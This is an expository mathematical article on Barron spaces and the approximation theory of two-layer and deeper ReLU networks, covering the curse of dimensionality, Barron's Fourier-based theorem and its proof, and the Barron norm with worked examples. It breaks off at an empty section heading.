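# Barron Spaces and the Search for Function Spaces of Deep Neural Networks

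## Two-layer networks, function norms and the curse of dimensionality

A Barron space is the set of functions that a neural network with one hidden layer can represent while its weights stay bounded, even if the layer has infinitely many neurons. It is named after the statistician Andrew Barron, who proved in 1993 that such networks approximate a certain class of functions at a rate that does not slow down as the number of input variables grows. Mathematicians now understand this space well. They have proposed several function spaces for networks with two or more hidden layers, which are more common in practice, but it is still unclear which of them, if any, is the right counterpart to Barron space. The search draws on approximation theory, the study of how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones.

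### Networks and how to count their layers

A network takes d numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_d), and returns one number. With a single hidden layer of m neurons it computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m).

Each w_k is a vector of d weights, w_k·x is the corresponding weighted sum of the inputs, b_k is a constant shift (the bias), and a_k scales the neuron's output. The activation function σ is always the rectified linear unit (ReLU) here, σ(t) = max(0, t). A single neuron is therefore zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other, and the graph of f is a continuous surface made of flat pieces. The network has m(d + 2) parameters, which is 102,000 for 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs.

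A deeper network passes the outputs of each layer to the next. It sets X_0 = x, computes X_l = σ(W_l X_(l−1) + b_l) for l = 1, …, L − 1, where σ acts on each coordinate separately, and outputs f(x) = W_L X_(L−1) + b_L. The depth L counts the weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2 and is called a two-layer network, and a three-layer network has two hidden layers. Some papers count hidden layers instead, including DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), *Neural Network Approximation*, and Nagler (2026), *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, so their L is one lower. This difference does not change their rates, which hold up to constant factors.

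### Norms, Banach spaces and unit balls

A function space is a collection of functions that contains all sums and multiples of its members. It usually comes with a norm, a number ‖f‖ that measures the size of f. One example is the space of Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] with f(0) = 0. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all x and y. The smallest such K is a norm on this space, and it measures how steep f gets. The function 3x has norm 3, and sin(10x) has norm 10 even though its values stay between −1 and 1.

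A norm must scale with the function, so that ‖cf‖ = |c|‖f‖, and it must obey the triangle inequality, ‖f + g‖ ≤ ‖f‖ + ‖g‖. Only the zero function may have norm zero, so the example requires f(0) = 0; otherwise nonzero constants would also have norm zero. The unit ball is the set of functions with norm at most one, which here are those whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Because of the triangle inequality, the unit ball is convex, so the average of two members is also a member. Convexity is one of the properties that fails for deep networks.

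A Banach space is a normed space that contains the limit of every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another in the norm. Finite two-layer ReLU networks do not form a Banach space under the Lipschitz norm. On [0, 1], each such network is a continuous piecewise linear function. The one that matches x² at n + 1 evenly spaced points differs from x² by a function with slope at most 1/n, so these networks converge to x² in the Lipschitz norm as n grows. But x² is not piecewise linear, so it is not a finite network. To get a Banach space, one has to add such limits, and there is more than one choice of which to add. The Barron space comes from adding the limits of two-layer networks whose weights stay under a common bound.

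### The curse of dimensionality

How many parameters does it take to approximate a Lipschitz function on the cube [0, 1]^d? Cut the cube into small cells of side h and use one constant per cell. The error is about h, and the number of cells is m = h^(−d), so the error is about m^(−1/d). Constants aside, this is what the rate amounts to:

| | d = 2 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for an error of 0.1 | 100 | 10^100 |
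| Error with a million parameters | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| Factor in parameters that halves the error | 4 | about 10^30 |

This exponential growth with d is the curse of dimensionality. Assuming a smooth target helps, though not by much. If the target lies in a Sobolev space, meaning that its derivatives up to some order α have finite mean square, the classical rate for polynomials, piecewise polynomials and truncated Fourier series is m^(−α/d) (E, Ma and colleagues, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, 2020). With 100 inputs, a rate of m^(−1/2) requires 50 derivatives. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) treats smoothness that grows in proportion to d as an unrealistic assumption, which seems right.

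No cleverer method avoids this. Divide the cube into N cells and place a small tent in each, with height proportional to the side of the cell. Give every tent a sign, up or down. All 2^N resulting functions are Lipschitz with the same constant, and an approximation whose error is smaller than the height of a tent must have the correct sign at the peak of every tent. Suppose a family of approximants has VC dimension m, meaning that it can produce every pattern of signs on some set of m points but on no set of m + 1 points. If N is slightly larger than m, the family must miss some pattern of signs at the peaks. Its error on the function with that pattern is then at least the height of a tent, which is of order m^(−1/d).

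DeVore and colleagues apply this argument to two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons and get a lower bound of order (m log m)^(−1/d) on the worst error. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) gives an upper bound of m^(−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor, so two-layer networks do about as well as a grid on this class. They also match classical methods on smoother targets. *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces* (Mao, Siegel and Xu, 2024) obtains the Sobolev rate, up to logarithms, for smoothness up to (d + 3)/2 in the ReLU case, which is a little surprising because ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

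Depth improves the approximation rate. Nagler proved that ReLU networks of width N and depth L, with bounded parameters, approximate functions of smoothness s with a worst-case error of exactly the order (N²L² log N)^(−s/d). If the width stays fixed and the depth grows, the exponent is twice the classical one. For Lipschitz functions of 100 variables and an error of 0.1, this reduces 10^100 parameters to roughly 10^50 layers, which is still impractical. The doubled exponent also requires weights that vary discontinuously with the target. By a lower bound that *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) takes from earlier work, a network whose weights vary continuously with the Lipschitz target needs at least a constant times ε^(−d) weights for error ε, as in the classical rate.

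So the curse of dimensionality comes from the class of target functions, regardless of the method. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that avoiding it requires a different class or extra assumptions about the target's structure.

### Why universal approximation does not settle the matter

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved universal approximation theorems. They showed that for every continuous function on the cube and every positive error, some two-layer network comes within that error, but they put no limit on the network's width. Among functions of 100 variables, σ(x_1 + … + x_100) is a single neuron, while a sum of tents with random signs, as above, may need more neurons than anyone could build. The theorems cover both functions in the same way, so they leave open the main question of which functions a network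 of practical width can approximate.

Universality does not set networks apart, since polynomials and every other family in common numerical use have it too. DeVore and colleagues write that "Universality is not at all special". *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) gives an extreme example. The formula θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos(⌊θ_3 x⌋)), where ⌊t⌋ rounds t down to a whole number, has three parameters and can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] as closely as one likes. The digits of θ_2 encode the target function. A parameter count can therefore be badly misleading unless something also limits the parameters' size or precision.

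### Matching a space to a method

In classical approximation theory, the goal is to find a function space that contains exactly the functions a method approximates at a given rate. This is established by a direct theorem, which shows that the method approximates every function in the space at that rate, and an inverse theorem, which shows that every function the method approximates at that rate lies in the space.

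An inverse theorem deduces a function's smoothness from how fast it can be approximated. Sums of sines and cosines are an example. If T is such a sum with frequencies up to n, Bernstein's inequality gives ‖T′‖ ≤ n‖T‖. Suppose sums T_n with frequencies up to n approximate f with error at most Cn^(−r). Then T_(2n) − T_n has size at most 2Cn^(−r), and by Bernstein its derivative has size at most 4Cn^(1−r). The differences for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on add up to f − T_1. If r is greater than 1, the series of their derivatives converges, so f has a derivative.

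Splines, which are piecewise polynomials, have a theory of the same kind. For one input variable it carries over to networks, because a two-layer ReLU network on a line is essentially a linear spline whose breakpoints can be anywhere. Free breakpoints help with functions such as √t, which is infinitely steep at 0 and so is not Lipschitz. With half of the n breakpoints crowded near 0, the error still falls at least as fast as 1/n. Pencho Petrushev proved the inverse theorem in 1988. The functions that such splines approximate at rate n^(−r), with r below 2, lie between two Besov spaces (a more finely graded relative of the Sobolev spaces) of the same smoothness r.

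DeVore and colleagues reported in 2020 that nobody could characterise the functions of more than one variable that two-layer networks approximate at a given rate, and they doubted that a definitive result was near. *Optimal Neural Network Approximation via Empirical Least Squares with Deterministic Samples* (2026) makes some progress, with a Bernstein inequality and an inverse theorem for networks on the sphere whose activation is a power of the ReLU.

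For high dimension, E and colleagues instead want a norm under which the squared error of the best m-neuron network is at most a constant times ‖f‖²/m, where the constant does not depend on d. Their inverse theorem assumes bounded weights rather than a convergence rate. If networks with a uniform bound on their weights converge to f, then ‖f‖ must be finite. There is also no hierarchy of smoothness orders, since in high dimension the error cannot fall much faster than m^(−1/2), the rate at which an average over m random samples converges.

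### Kernels, weight decay and two measures of complexity

The easiest case of such a match is a two-layer network whose inner weights are drawn at random and then fixed, so that training fits only the outer coefficients a_k. Its natural space is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the function space of a kernel method. (A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product.) It contains the functions f(x) = ∫ a(w) σ(w·x) dπ(w), where π is the distribution of the inner weights, and the squared norm is the smallest possible value of ∫ a(w)² dπ(w). E and colleagues prove a direct and an inverse theorem for this case too. The limitation is that the features σ(w·x) are fixed before anyone has seen the data, so training cannot adapt them to the target.

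Ordinary training adjusts all the weights, usually with a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares, called weight decay. The same function can have different penalties depending on its weights. For example, σ(x) and 10σ(x/10) are equal, but their sums of squared weights are 2 and 100.01. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, therefore assign each function the smallest penalty over all parameter settings that produce it. They build a function space from this representation cost.

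Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of functions fits noise. It is the average, over random assignments of signs to n data points, of the best correlation that any function in the class achieves with the signs. If all functions in the class are bounded, then with high probability the gap between training and test error is at most of the order of this average plus a term of order 1/√n. For the unit ball of Lipschitz functions, the worst gap shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so the curse of dimensionality affects the number of samples needed as well as the number of neurons. For the unit ball of the Barron space, it shrinks like n^(−1/2). With a million samples and 100 inputs, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.87 for the Lipschitz ball and 0.001 for the Barron ball.

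The metric entropy of a function class is the logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it. In base 2, this is the number of bits needed to specify a member to within ε. For Lipschitz functions it grows like ε^(−d). Mao and Xu ask instead for the best error that m bits allow, which scales as m^(−1/d) for functions with one square-integrable derivative and as m^(−1/2−3/(2d)) for the Barron unit ball. At d = 100 these rates are m^(−0.01) and m^(−0.515). They conclude that dimension-free rates come from the smaller class of targets and that the architecture contributes little. Every Barron function is Lipschitz, as stated in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026), so the Barron class is a restriction. An entropy bound cannot determine whether this restriction is useful, because that depends on whether the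 class contains the functions people want to fit.

For two-layer networks, E and colleagues set out two theorems showing that Barron space is a good match. A function f with finite Barron norm is within a constant times ‖f‖/√m of some network with m neurons, and a continuous function that is the pointwise limit of two-layer networks with total weight at most C has Barron norm at most C. For deeper networks there are several rival constructions. Some nest one layer inside another and bound the products of weights along each path through the network. Others start from the penalty that weight decay induces on functions, compose shallow spaces, or treat a very deep residual network as a continuous flow. The resulting spaces need not be of the same kind. For the weight-decay penalty, Ongie and Parhi proved that beyond depth 2 the unit ball is not convex when the network has at least two inputs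 and two outputs, so it cannot be the unit ball of any norm.

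## Barron's 1993 theorem and its Fourier condition

The first dimension-free guarantee for two-layer networks did not start from a space of networks. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, put a condition on the target function instead. The condition uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function of d variables as a sum of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

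Here ω is a vector of d frequencies. The wave e^(iω·x) oscillates along the direction of ω and is constant at right angles to it, and the complex number f̂(ω) sets its height and phase. Barron's constant adds up the heights of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

Integrals of this kind, with various powers of |ω|, are now called spectral Barron norms. The gradient of f has the Fourier transform iω f̂(ω), so C_f is the total amplitude of the waves that make up the gradient. If C_f is finite, the slope of f never exceeds it. But a bounded slope does not guarantee that C_f is finite, and no simple condition on derivatives is equivalent to Barron's.

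### The theorem and a worked example

Take a function f with finite C_f, a ball of radius r around the origin, and any probability distribution μ on that ball. Let φ be sigmoidal, meaning a bounded function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Then for every m there is a network f_m(x) = c_0 + c_1 φ(a_1·x + b_1) + … + c_m φ(a_m·x + b_m) with

∫ (f − f_m)² dμ ≤ (2rC_f)²/m.

The outer weights satisfy |c_1| + … + |c_m| ≤ 2rC_f. In a note added in proof, Barron removed the factor of 2, so the squared error is at most (rC_f)²/m. For a domain B of another shape, the same bound holds with rC_f replaced by

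N = ∫ |ω|_B |f̂(ω)| dω,

where |ω|_B is the largest value of |ω·x| for x in B. N is the norm that matters for the error.

Suppose N = 10 and the target is a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The bound on the squared error, 100/m, must then be at most 0.01, so 10,000 sigmoidal neurons suffice, however many variables the function has. With 100 inputs, that network has 1,020,001 parameters. The original constant would give 40,000 neurons. ReLU networks need at most twice as many neurons as sigmoidal ones because, as *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) points out, σ(t) − σ(t − 1) is sigmoidal when σ is the ReLU.

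For comparison, suppose we use a grid with one constant per cell to approximate functions on the 100-dimensional cube of side 1 centred at the origin. The function 20x_1 has a norm of at most 10 on this cube, and approximating it to within 0.1 requires cutting the x_1 axis into 58 pieces. If we fix the grid before knowing which variable matters, we have to cut all 100 axes that finely, which makes about 10^176 cells.

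### The proof

The idea is to write f as an average of infinitely many neurons and then replace the average by a random sample.

Write f̂(ω) as its size |f̂(ω)| times a phase e^(iθ(ω)). Since f is real, only the real parts of the waves survive, and subtracting the value at the origin gives

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

This is already an infinitely wide two-layer network, but with cosines as the activation. To get sigmoids, look at one wave. It depends on x only through the number z = u·x, where u is the unit vector in the direction of ω, and z lies between −r and r. Call the bracket h(z). It is zero at z = 0 and its slope is at most |ω|. The fundamental theorem of calculus turns it into steps:

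h(z) = ∫_0^r h′(t) 1[z ≥ t] dt − ∫_(−r)^0 h′(t) 1[z ≤ t] dt,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each step is a neuron with a hard threshold as its activation. The weights in front of the steps add up, in absolute value, to at most 2r|ω|. Multiply by |f̂(ω)| and integrate over ω, and f − f(0) becomes a combination of threshold neurons whose total weight M is at most 2rC_f. This is where the factor |ω| in Barron's constant comes from: a fast wave goes up and down more often, so it takes more steps to build.

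Now draw one neuron at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. Let V(x) be the output of that neuron times M, with the sign of its weight. The average of V(x) over the draw is exactly f(x) − f(0). Draw m neurons independently and average their V's. The errors of different draws are independent and have mean zero, so their products vanish in expectation, and what remains is

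expected squared error at x = Var V(x)/m ≤ M²/m ≤ (2rC_f)²/m.

The bound still holds after averaging over x, for any distribution μ. Since the expected error over all draws is within the bound, at least one draw gives a network whose error is also within it. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* presents the argument in this form, with a different convention for the Fourier transform. Barron's improved constant comes from shifting each neuron's output from {0, 1} to {−1/2, 1/2}, which halves the largest value of |V| and changes only the constant c_0.

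A smooth sigmoid can approximate a threshold as closely as desired if its inner weights are large enough. For the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and a network of m neurons, Barron showed that inner weights on a scale of about √m ln m keep the error of order 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, that means large inner weights of around 900.

The variance calculation does not depend on the input dimension. In any Hilbert space, a point in the convex hull of a set whose members have length at most b lies within b/√m of an average of m members of the set. Barron took this lemma from functional analysis, where Pisier (1981), in *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey*, had presented it as an unpublished result of Bernard Maurey. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats it as an approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem. The exact theorem needs up to d + 1 points of the set in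 d dimensions, while the approximate version allows some error so that the number of points does not depend on d.

Barron extended the result to inputs with infinitely many coordinates, such as a signal x(t) on the interval [0, 1]. Each inner weight is then also a function of t. One example is the function exp(−½∬ x(s)x(t)R(s,t) ds dt), where R is a correlation function with R(t,t) = 1. Its constant is at most 1, so on the unit ball even the weaker form of the theorem bounds the squared error by 4/m, and 400 neurons are enough for an error of 0.1.

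*A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space* (Jones, 1992) reached the same rate by adding neurons one at a time instead of sampling them all at once. Each new approximation is a weighted average of the old one and a single new element g. Let e² be the old squared error and α the weight on the old approximation. If g were picked at random as above, the cross term would vanish on average, so some g gives a new squared error of at most α²e² + (1 − α)²b². The best α makes this bound e²b²/(e² + b²), so the reciprocal of the squared error grows by at least 1/b² with each neuron, and after m neurons the squared error is at most b²/m. Barron refined the constant and used the result to argue that one can fit a network one neuron at a time. Each step still requires a nonconvex search over d + 1 parameters, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably does this in time polynomial in d.

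The first formula of the proof is a combination of cosines, so sampling m cosines from it gives the same error rate without sigmoids. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) credits this remark to Emmanuel Candès's dissertation. Barron made much the same point in 1993, adding that sigmoids were worth studying because people were using them.

### Where the dimension stays

The number of parameters grows with d, but only linearly. The more serious dependence is in C_f, which is an integral over d-dimensional space.

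For the Gaussian f(x) = e^(−|x|²/2), the constant C_f is small. The Fourier transform is (2π)^(−d/2) e^(−|ω|²/2), the density of d independent standard normal variables, so C_f is the average length of a standard normal vector, which is at most √d. With 100 inputs on the unit ball, the norm N is about 10, the case worked out above. This function is easy to approximate on the unit ball, because it stays between 0.61 and 1 there and a constant already comes within 0.2 of it. On a ball of radius 10, the norm is 100 and the guarantee requires a million neurons.

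A small change in a function can make the constant C_f grow exponentially with the dimension d. Let g(t) = (9 cos t − cos 3t)/8. With c = cos t this equals (3c − c³)/2, so g stays between −1 and 1. The absolute amplitudes of its waves add up to 9/8 + 1/8 = 5/4. The product f(x) = g(x_1) g(x_2) … g(x_d) also stays between −1 and 1. Multiplying functions of separate variables multiplies their total amplitudes, so the total for f is (5/4)^d. Every wave in f has a frequency of at least √d, so C_f ≥ √d (5/4)^d. This bound is about 29 for 10 variables and about 5 × 10^10 for 100. The Gaussian is also a product, but each of its factors has a total of exactly 1, so its total is 1 for every d. Barron warned that functions depending only on |x| typically have constants that grow exponentially with d, with the Gaussian as an exception.

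Barron also notes that shifting a function leaves C_f unchanged, scaling the input by a factor a multiplies it by |a|, and the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A ridge function g(u·x), with u a unit vector, has the same constant as the one-variable function g for every d. Functions with ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 continuous derivatives have a finite norm on every ball, but this condition requires 52 derivatives when d = 100, and the norm can still be exponentially large.

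All these values come from a formula for f on the whole of space, but the theorem bounds the error only on the domain B. We can therefore change f outside B and apply the theorem to the extension with the smallest norm. A large value of C_f does not prove that networks approximate f badly, because another extension may have a much smaller norm. For example, the majority function is 1 if at least half of d bits are 1. Barron cites a result of Siu and Bruck that the sum of the absolute values of its 2^d Fourier coefficients on {0, 1}^d grows faster than any polynomial in d. But majority depends only on x_1 + … + x_d, and a smooth step in that sum agrees with it at every point of {0, 1}^d and has a norm of order d. Barron left the problem of finding the best extension open.

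### Why fixed features cannot keep up

Polynomials of a given degree, splines on a given grid and networks with frozen inner weights all have the form c_1 h_1(x) + … + c_m h_m(x), where the features h_k are the same for every target and only the coefficients adapt. Barron proved that for every choice of m features, some function with norm at most C on the unit cube has a root-mean-square error of at least

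κ (C/d) m^(−1/d),

where κ is a constant of at least 1/(8πe^(π−1)), about 0.005. So in the worst case halving the error can take 2^d times as many features, against four times as many neurons.

The proof starts with 2m orthonormal functions, which have length one and are perpendicular to one another in the space of square-integrable functions. The squared lengths of their projections onto the span of m features add up to at most m, an average of at most 1/2 per function, so at least one function has a squared distance of 1/2 or more from the span. Barron uses the waves cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector of whole numbers k_1, …, k_d ≥ 0. They are perpendicular on the unit cube, and with the norm capped at C each may have height C/(2π(k_1 + … + k_d)). If at least 2m of these waves have a sum k_1 + … + k_d of at most K, one of them is at least C/(4πK) away from the span.

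With C = 10 and K = 7, that distance is 0.114, and we can count the vectors k directly. The table compares this count with the 10,000 neurons that reach an error of 0.1 on the same class of functions.

| Input variables | Neurons that suffice | Parameters in that network | Fixed features that do not suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 120,001 | 9,724 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,020,001 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
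| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,020,001 | 1.0 × 10^17 |

The lower bound rules out fixed features doing as well as the network with 100 variables, but not with 10. The last column grows like d^7, which is impractical but not exponential. Exponential growth in d requires the norm to grow with d or the target error to shrink. Barron's general formula does not show this. With C = 10 and 100 variables, it gives a lower bound of only 0.0005 even for a single feature. *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?* (2020) objects that for fixed C the formula tends to zero as d grows, so it is of little practical use for showing that fixed features are worse. The objection applies to the formula, but the counting argument behind it gives a much stronger bound.

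A network can adapt its inner weights to the target. Suppose the hard function is one of the waves with k_1 + … + k_d = 7, which has height 0.23. It varies only in the direction of k and crosses zero 14 times over the cube. Fourteen threshold neurons with inner weights k, one at each crossing, produce a square wave that matches it with an error of 0.07. A method with fixed features must include all the possible directions beforehand, and there are billions of them.

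Barron's lower bound relies on a construction specific to sigmoidal activations, and it shows only that hard functions exist. Wu and Long (2021) set out to remove both limitations in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks*. For inputs on the sphere, they proved that the squared error of the best m fixed features on two-layer ReLU networks with bounded weights is at least of order m^(−3/(d−1)), up to a factor polynomial in 1/d. Whatever m features are fixed, even a single ReLU neuron pointing in a random direction is this hard to approximate on average.

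They also found that the advantage disappears if the activation is smooth and the inner weights are no larger than 1. In that case, some choice of m fixed features has a squared error of at most d/m, and polynomials do about as well as networks. So a network gains little from choosing its directions unless its neurons can also bend sharply. For smooth activations resembling the sigmoid or the ReLU, the advantage returns once the inner weights are allowed to grow like a power of d.

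### From sigmoids to ReLU networks with bounded weights

Barron's rate extends to ReLU networks through the pair σ(t) − σ(t − 1). However, the pair needs a steep slope to approximate a hard threshold, so the weights grow without limit as the approximation improves. A space of networks with bounded weights requires a stronger condition.

Building a one-variable function from ReLUs instead of steps uses its second derivative, because a ReLU changes slope where a step changes value. The second derivative of a wave has size |ω|², so the total weight stays finite if ∫ |ω|² |f̂(ω)| dω is finite. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) states the bound for the cube [0, 1]^d. Let γ be this integral with |ω| replaced by |ω_1| + … + |ω_d|. Then the least total weight of ReLU neurons that represent f is at most 2γ plus a term for the value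 and gradient of f at the origin. The second power can make γ much larger than Barron's constant. For the Gaussian, Barron's constant is at most √d, while γ computed from the same transform is about 0.64d², or 6,400 for 100 variables.

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, report that Makovoz improved the exponent in the rate from −1/2 to −1/2 − 1/(2d) in 1996. The improvement makes little difference when the dimension d is large.

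The Fourier condition is sufficient for ReLU networks but not necessary. The lecture notes *The Barron space* (Wu, 2021) give a one-variable counterexample, the triangle max(1 − |x|, 0). It equals σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1), so three neurons represent it exactly. If the Fourier integral with weight |ω|² were finite, the function would have a continuous second derivative. The triangle has corners, so its Fourier norm is infinite under every extension. Because of this mismatch, E and colleagues defined the Barron norm without the Fourier transform, as the least total weight in an integral of ReLU neurons.

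## The Barron space and its norm

To define a norm without the Fourier transform, E and colleagues start from the network itself and let its width grow without limit. One neuron is a triple (a, w, b) of an outer weight, inner weights and a bias. An infinitely wide network replaces the list of neurons with a probability distribution ρ over such triples, and its output is the average

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x + b) dρ(a, w, b), for x in the cube [0, 1]^d.

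Write ‖w‖₁ for |w_1| + … + |w_d|, and call |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|) the strength of a neuron. The Barron norm of f is the least average strength that produces f:

‖f‖_B = inf ∫ |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|) dρ(a, w, b).

The infimum, or greatest lower bound, runs over all distributions ρ that represent f on the cube. The Barron space is the set of continuous functions with finite norm. The same definition works on any bounded domain.

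On the cube, |w·x + b| never exceeds ‖w‖₁ + |b|, and it reaches this value when the weights and the bias all have the same sign. So a neuron's output never exceeds its strength, and |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖_B.

A finite network with m neurons fits the definition if we give each neuron probability 1/m and multiply its outer weight by m. The average strength is then the sum of |a_k|(‖w_k‖₁ + |b_k|) over the neurons, which is the network's path norm. The Barron norm can be much smaller because neurons in a network may cancel. Wu's lecture notes give the example σ(x_1) = σ(x_1) + rσ(x_2) − rσ(x_2). The right-hand side has path norm 1 + 2r, which can be arbitrarily large, while the function has Barron norm 1.

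### Why the exponent does not matter

E and colleagues define a norm for every exponent p from 1 to ∞ by averaging the p-th power of the strength, taking the p-th root, and minimising over ρ. For p = ∞, the norm uses the largest strength instead of an average. For the ReLU, all these norms are equal, even though a larger p puts a stricter condition on ρ, since a distribution can have a finite average strength and still contain arbitrarily strong neurons.

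The reason is that σ(ct) = cσ(t) for c > 0 (positive homogeneity). We can therefore divide a neuron's inner weights and bias by ‖w‖₁ + |b| and multiply its outer weight by the same number, which makes the absolute value of the outer weight equal to the neuron's strength. We can then change a neuron's strength and adjust its probability to keep its contribution to f the same. For example, take two neurons with probability 1/2 each and strengths 1 and 9. The average strength is 5, the root mean square is 6.4 and the maximum is 9. If we give both neurons strength 5 and change the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, their contributions to f are still 0.5 and 4.5, but all three measures equal 5. In general, if the average strength is M, some distribution gives the same function with every neuron at strength M.

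The two approximation theorems rely on this freedom, because the sampling argument needs a finite mean square and the converse needs a bound on every neuron.

### The direct and inverse theorems

The direct theorem covers every f in the Barron space, every probability distribution μ on the cube and every m. It provides a network f_m with m neurons and path norm at most 2‖f‖_B such that

∫ (f − f_m)² dμ ≤ 3‖f‖_B²/m.

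E and colleagues prove it by drawing m neurons at random from ρ, as in the proof of Barron's theorem. Up to an arbitrarily small excess, the average squared error over the draws is at most ‖f‖_B²/m and the average path norm is at most ‖f‖_B. The factors 3 and 2 allow a single draw to satisfy both bounds. At most about a third of the draws have at least three times the average error, and at most about half have at least twice the average path norm, so at least about a sixth stay below both thresholds.

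These factors can be avoided if every neuron in ρ has strength M. Every draw then gives a network with path norm exactly M, so only the error remains to be bounded. Both constants drop to 1, again up to an arbitrarily small excess. For a function of norm 10 and an error of 0.1, this reduces the number of neurons from 30,000 to 10,000.

Barron's 1993 theorem has no such bound on the path norm, because its inner weights grow as the approximation improves.

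The inverse theorem applies to any sequence of two-layer networks, of any widths, whose path norms are all at most Q. If the sequence converges to a continuous function f at every point of the cube, then f lies in the Barron space and ‖f‖_B ≤ Q.

The proof turns each network into a probability distribution over neurons, each described by a triple (a, w, b) with |a| ≤ Q and ‖w‖₁ + |b| ≤ 1. The set of such triples is closed and bounded, so no probability mass can escape to infinity, and a subsequence of the distributions converges to some distribution ρ*. A neuron's output depends continuously on its triple, so the networks' outputs converge too, and ρ* represents f. According to Wu's notes, giving each of m neurons probability 1/m can fail, because some outer weights may then be as large as mQ.

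Without the bound Q, the conclusion is false. The two-neuron networks mσ(x − 1/2) − mσ(x − 1/2 − 1/m) converge to a discontinuous step function at 1/2, and their path norms grow in proportion to m.

Together, the theorems make the Barron space a natural function space for two-layer ReLU networks. A continuous function belongs to it exactly when two-layer networks with a common bound on the path norm converge to it. With the improved constants, ‖f‖_B is the smallest path-norm bound under which such networks can converge to f.

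This match applies only to networks with bounded weights, though, and the Barron space leaves out some functions that networks approximate quickly. A function in the space has slope at most ‖f‖_B in every coordinate direction, which excludes √x on [0, 1], whose slope is unbounded near 0. Two-layer networks still approximate √x at a rate of 1/m, faster than the direct theorem guarantees for functions in the space, but their path norms grow without limit.

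### One input variable and the triangle

With one input we can compute the norm almost by hand. The neuron aσ(wx + b) has a corner at t = −b/w, where its slope changes by |a||w| in absolute value. Its strength is |a|(|w| + |b|) = |a||w|(1 + |t|). A slope change of size s at the point t therefore costs at least s(1 + |t|), and adding up the changes gives

‖f‖_B ≥ ∫ (1 + |t|) |f″(t)| dt,

where a corner in f counts as a point mass in f″. In the other direction, Taylor's formula on [0, 1],

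f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫_0^1 f″(t) σ(x − t) dt,

is already an infinitely wide network with finite total strength whenever the integral of |f″| is finite. So a function on an interval lies in the Barron space exactly when its slope has finite total variation, meaning that the total amount by which the slope rises and falls is finite. For x² on [0, 1] both bounds give a norm of 3. For sin(10x), whose Lipschitz norm is 10, the total variation of the slope is about 62.

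The triangle function max(0, 1 − |x|) is the standard example for this norm. The three neurons in its representation σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x) have strengths 1·(1 + 1) = 2, 1·(1 + 1) = 2 and 2·(1 + 0) = 2, so the path norm is 6. No other representation has a smaller path norm on [−2, 2], because the corners at −1, 0 and 1 have slope changes of 1, 2 and 1, and each corner adds at least 2. The Barron norm on this interval is therefore 6.

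On the smaller interval [−1, 1], the function's only interior corner is at 0. Wu (2023), in *Embedding Inequalities for Barron-Type Spaces*, writes the function as σ(1) − σ(x) − σ(−x), which has path norm 3, the smallest possible. The corner at 0 requires neurons with zero bias and total strength at least 2. These neurons output 0 at x = 0, so other neurons of total strength at least 1 must produce the value 1 there. The norm of a function therefore depends on the domain, and Wu warns that a careless choice of extension can make an estimate of the norm very loose.

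Wu's 2023 paper also strengthens the earlier result that the triangle's Fourier norm with weight |ω|² is infinite. It shows that the norm is infinite for every extension even with weight |ω|, as in Barron's own condition. If some extension had a finite integral ∫ |ω||f̂(ω)| dω, we could differentiate f = ∫ e^(iωx) f̂(ω) dω under the integral sign and get a continuous derivative, but the triangle is not differentiable at 0. So the triangle, which is a network of three neurons, falls outside the class for which Barron proved the 1993 theorem.

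There are also functions that satisfy Barron's condition but lie outside the Barron space. One example is the sum of sin(13^k πx)/(26^k π) over k = 1, 2, 3, …, which *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) uses for a different purpose. The kth term has frequency 13^k π and height 1/(26^k π), and their product is 2^(−k), so Barron's integral converges. The function's slope is the sum of 2^(−k) cos(13^k πx), a Weierstrass function, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. A function of finite total variation is differentiable almost everywhere, so the slope has infinite total variation and the Barron norm is infinite.

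### F₁ and the variation spaces

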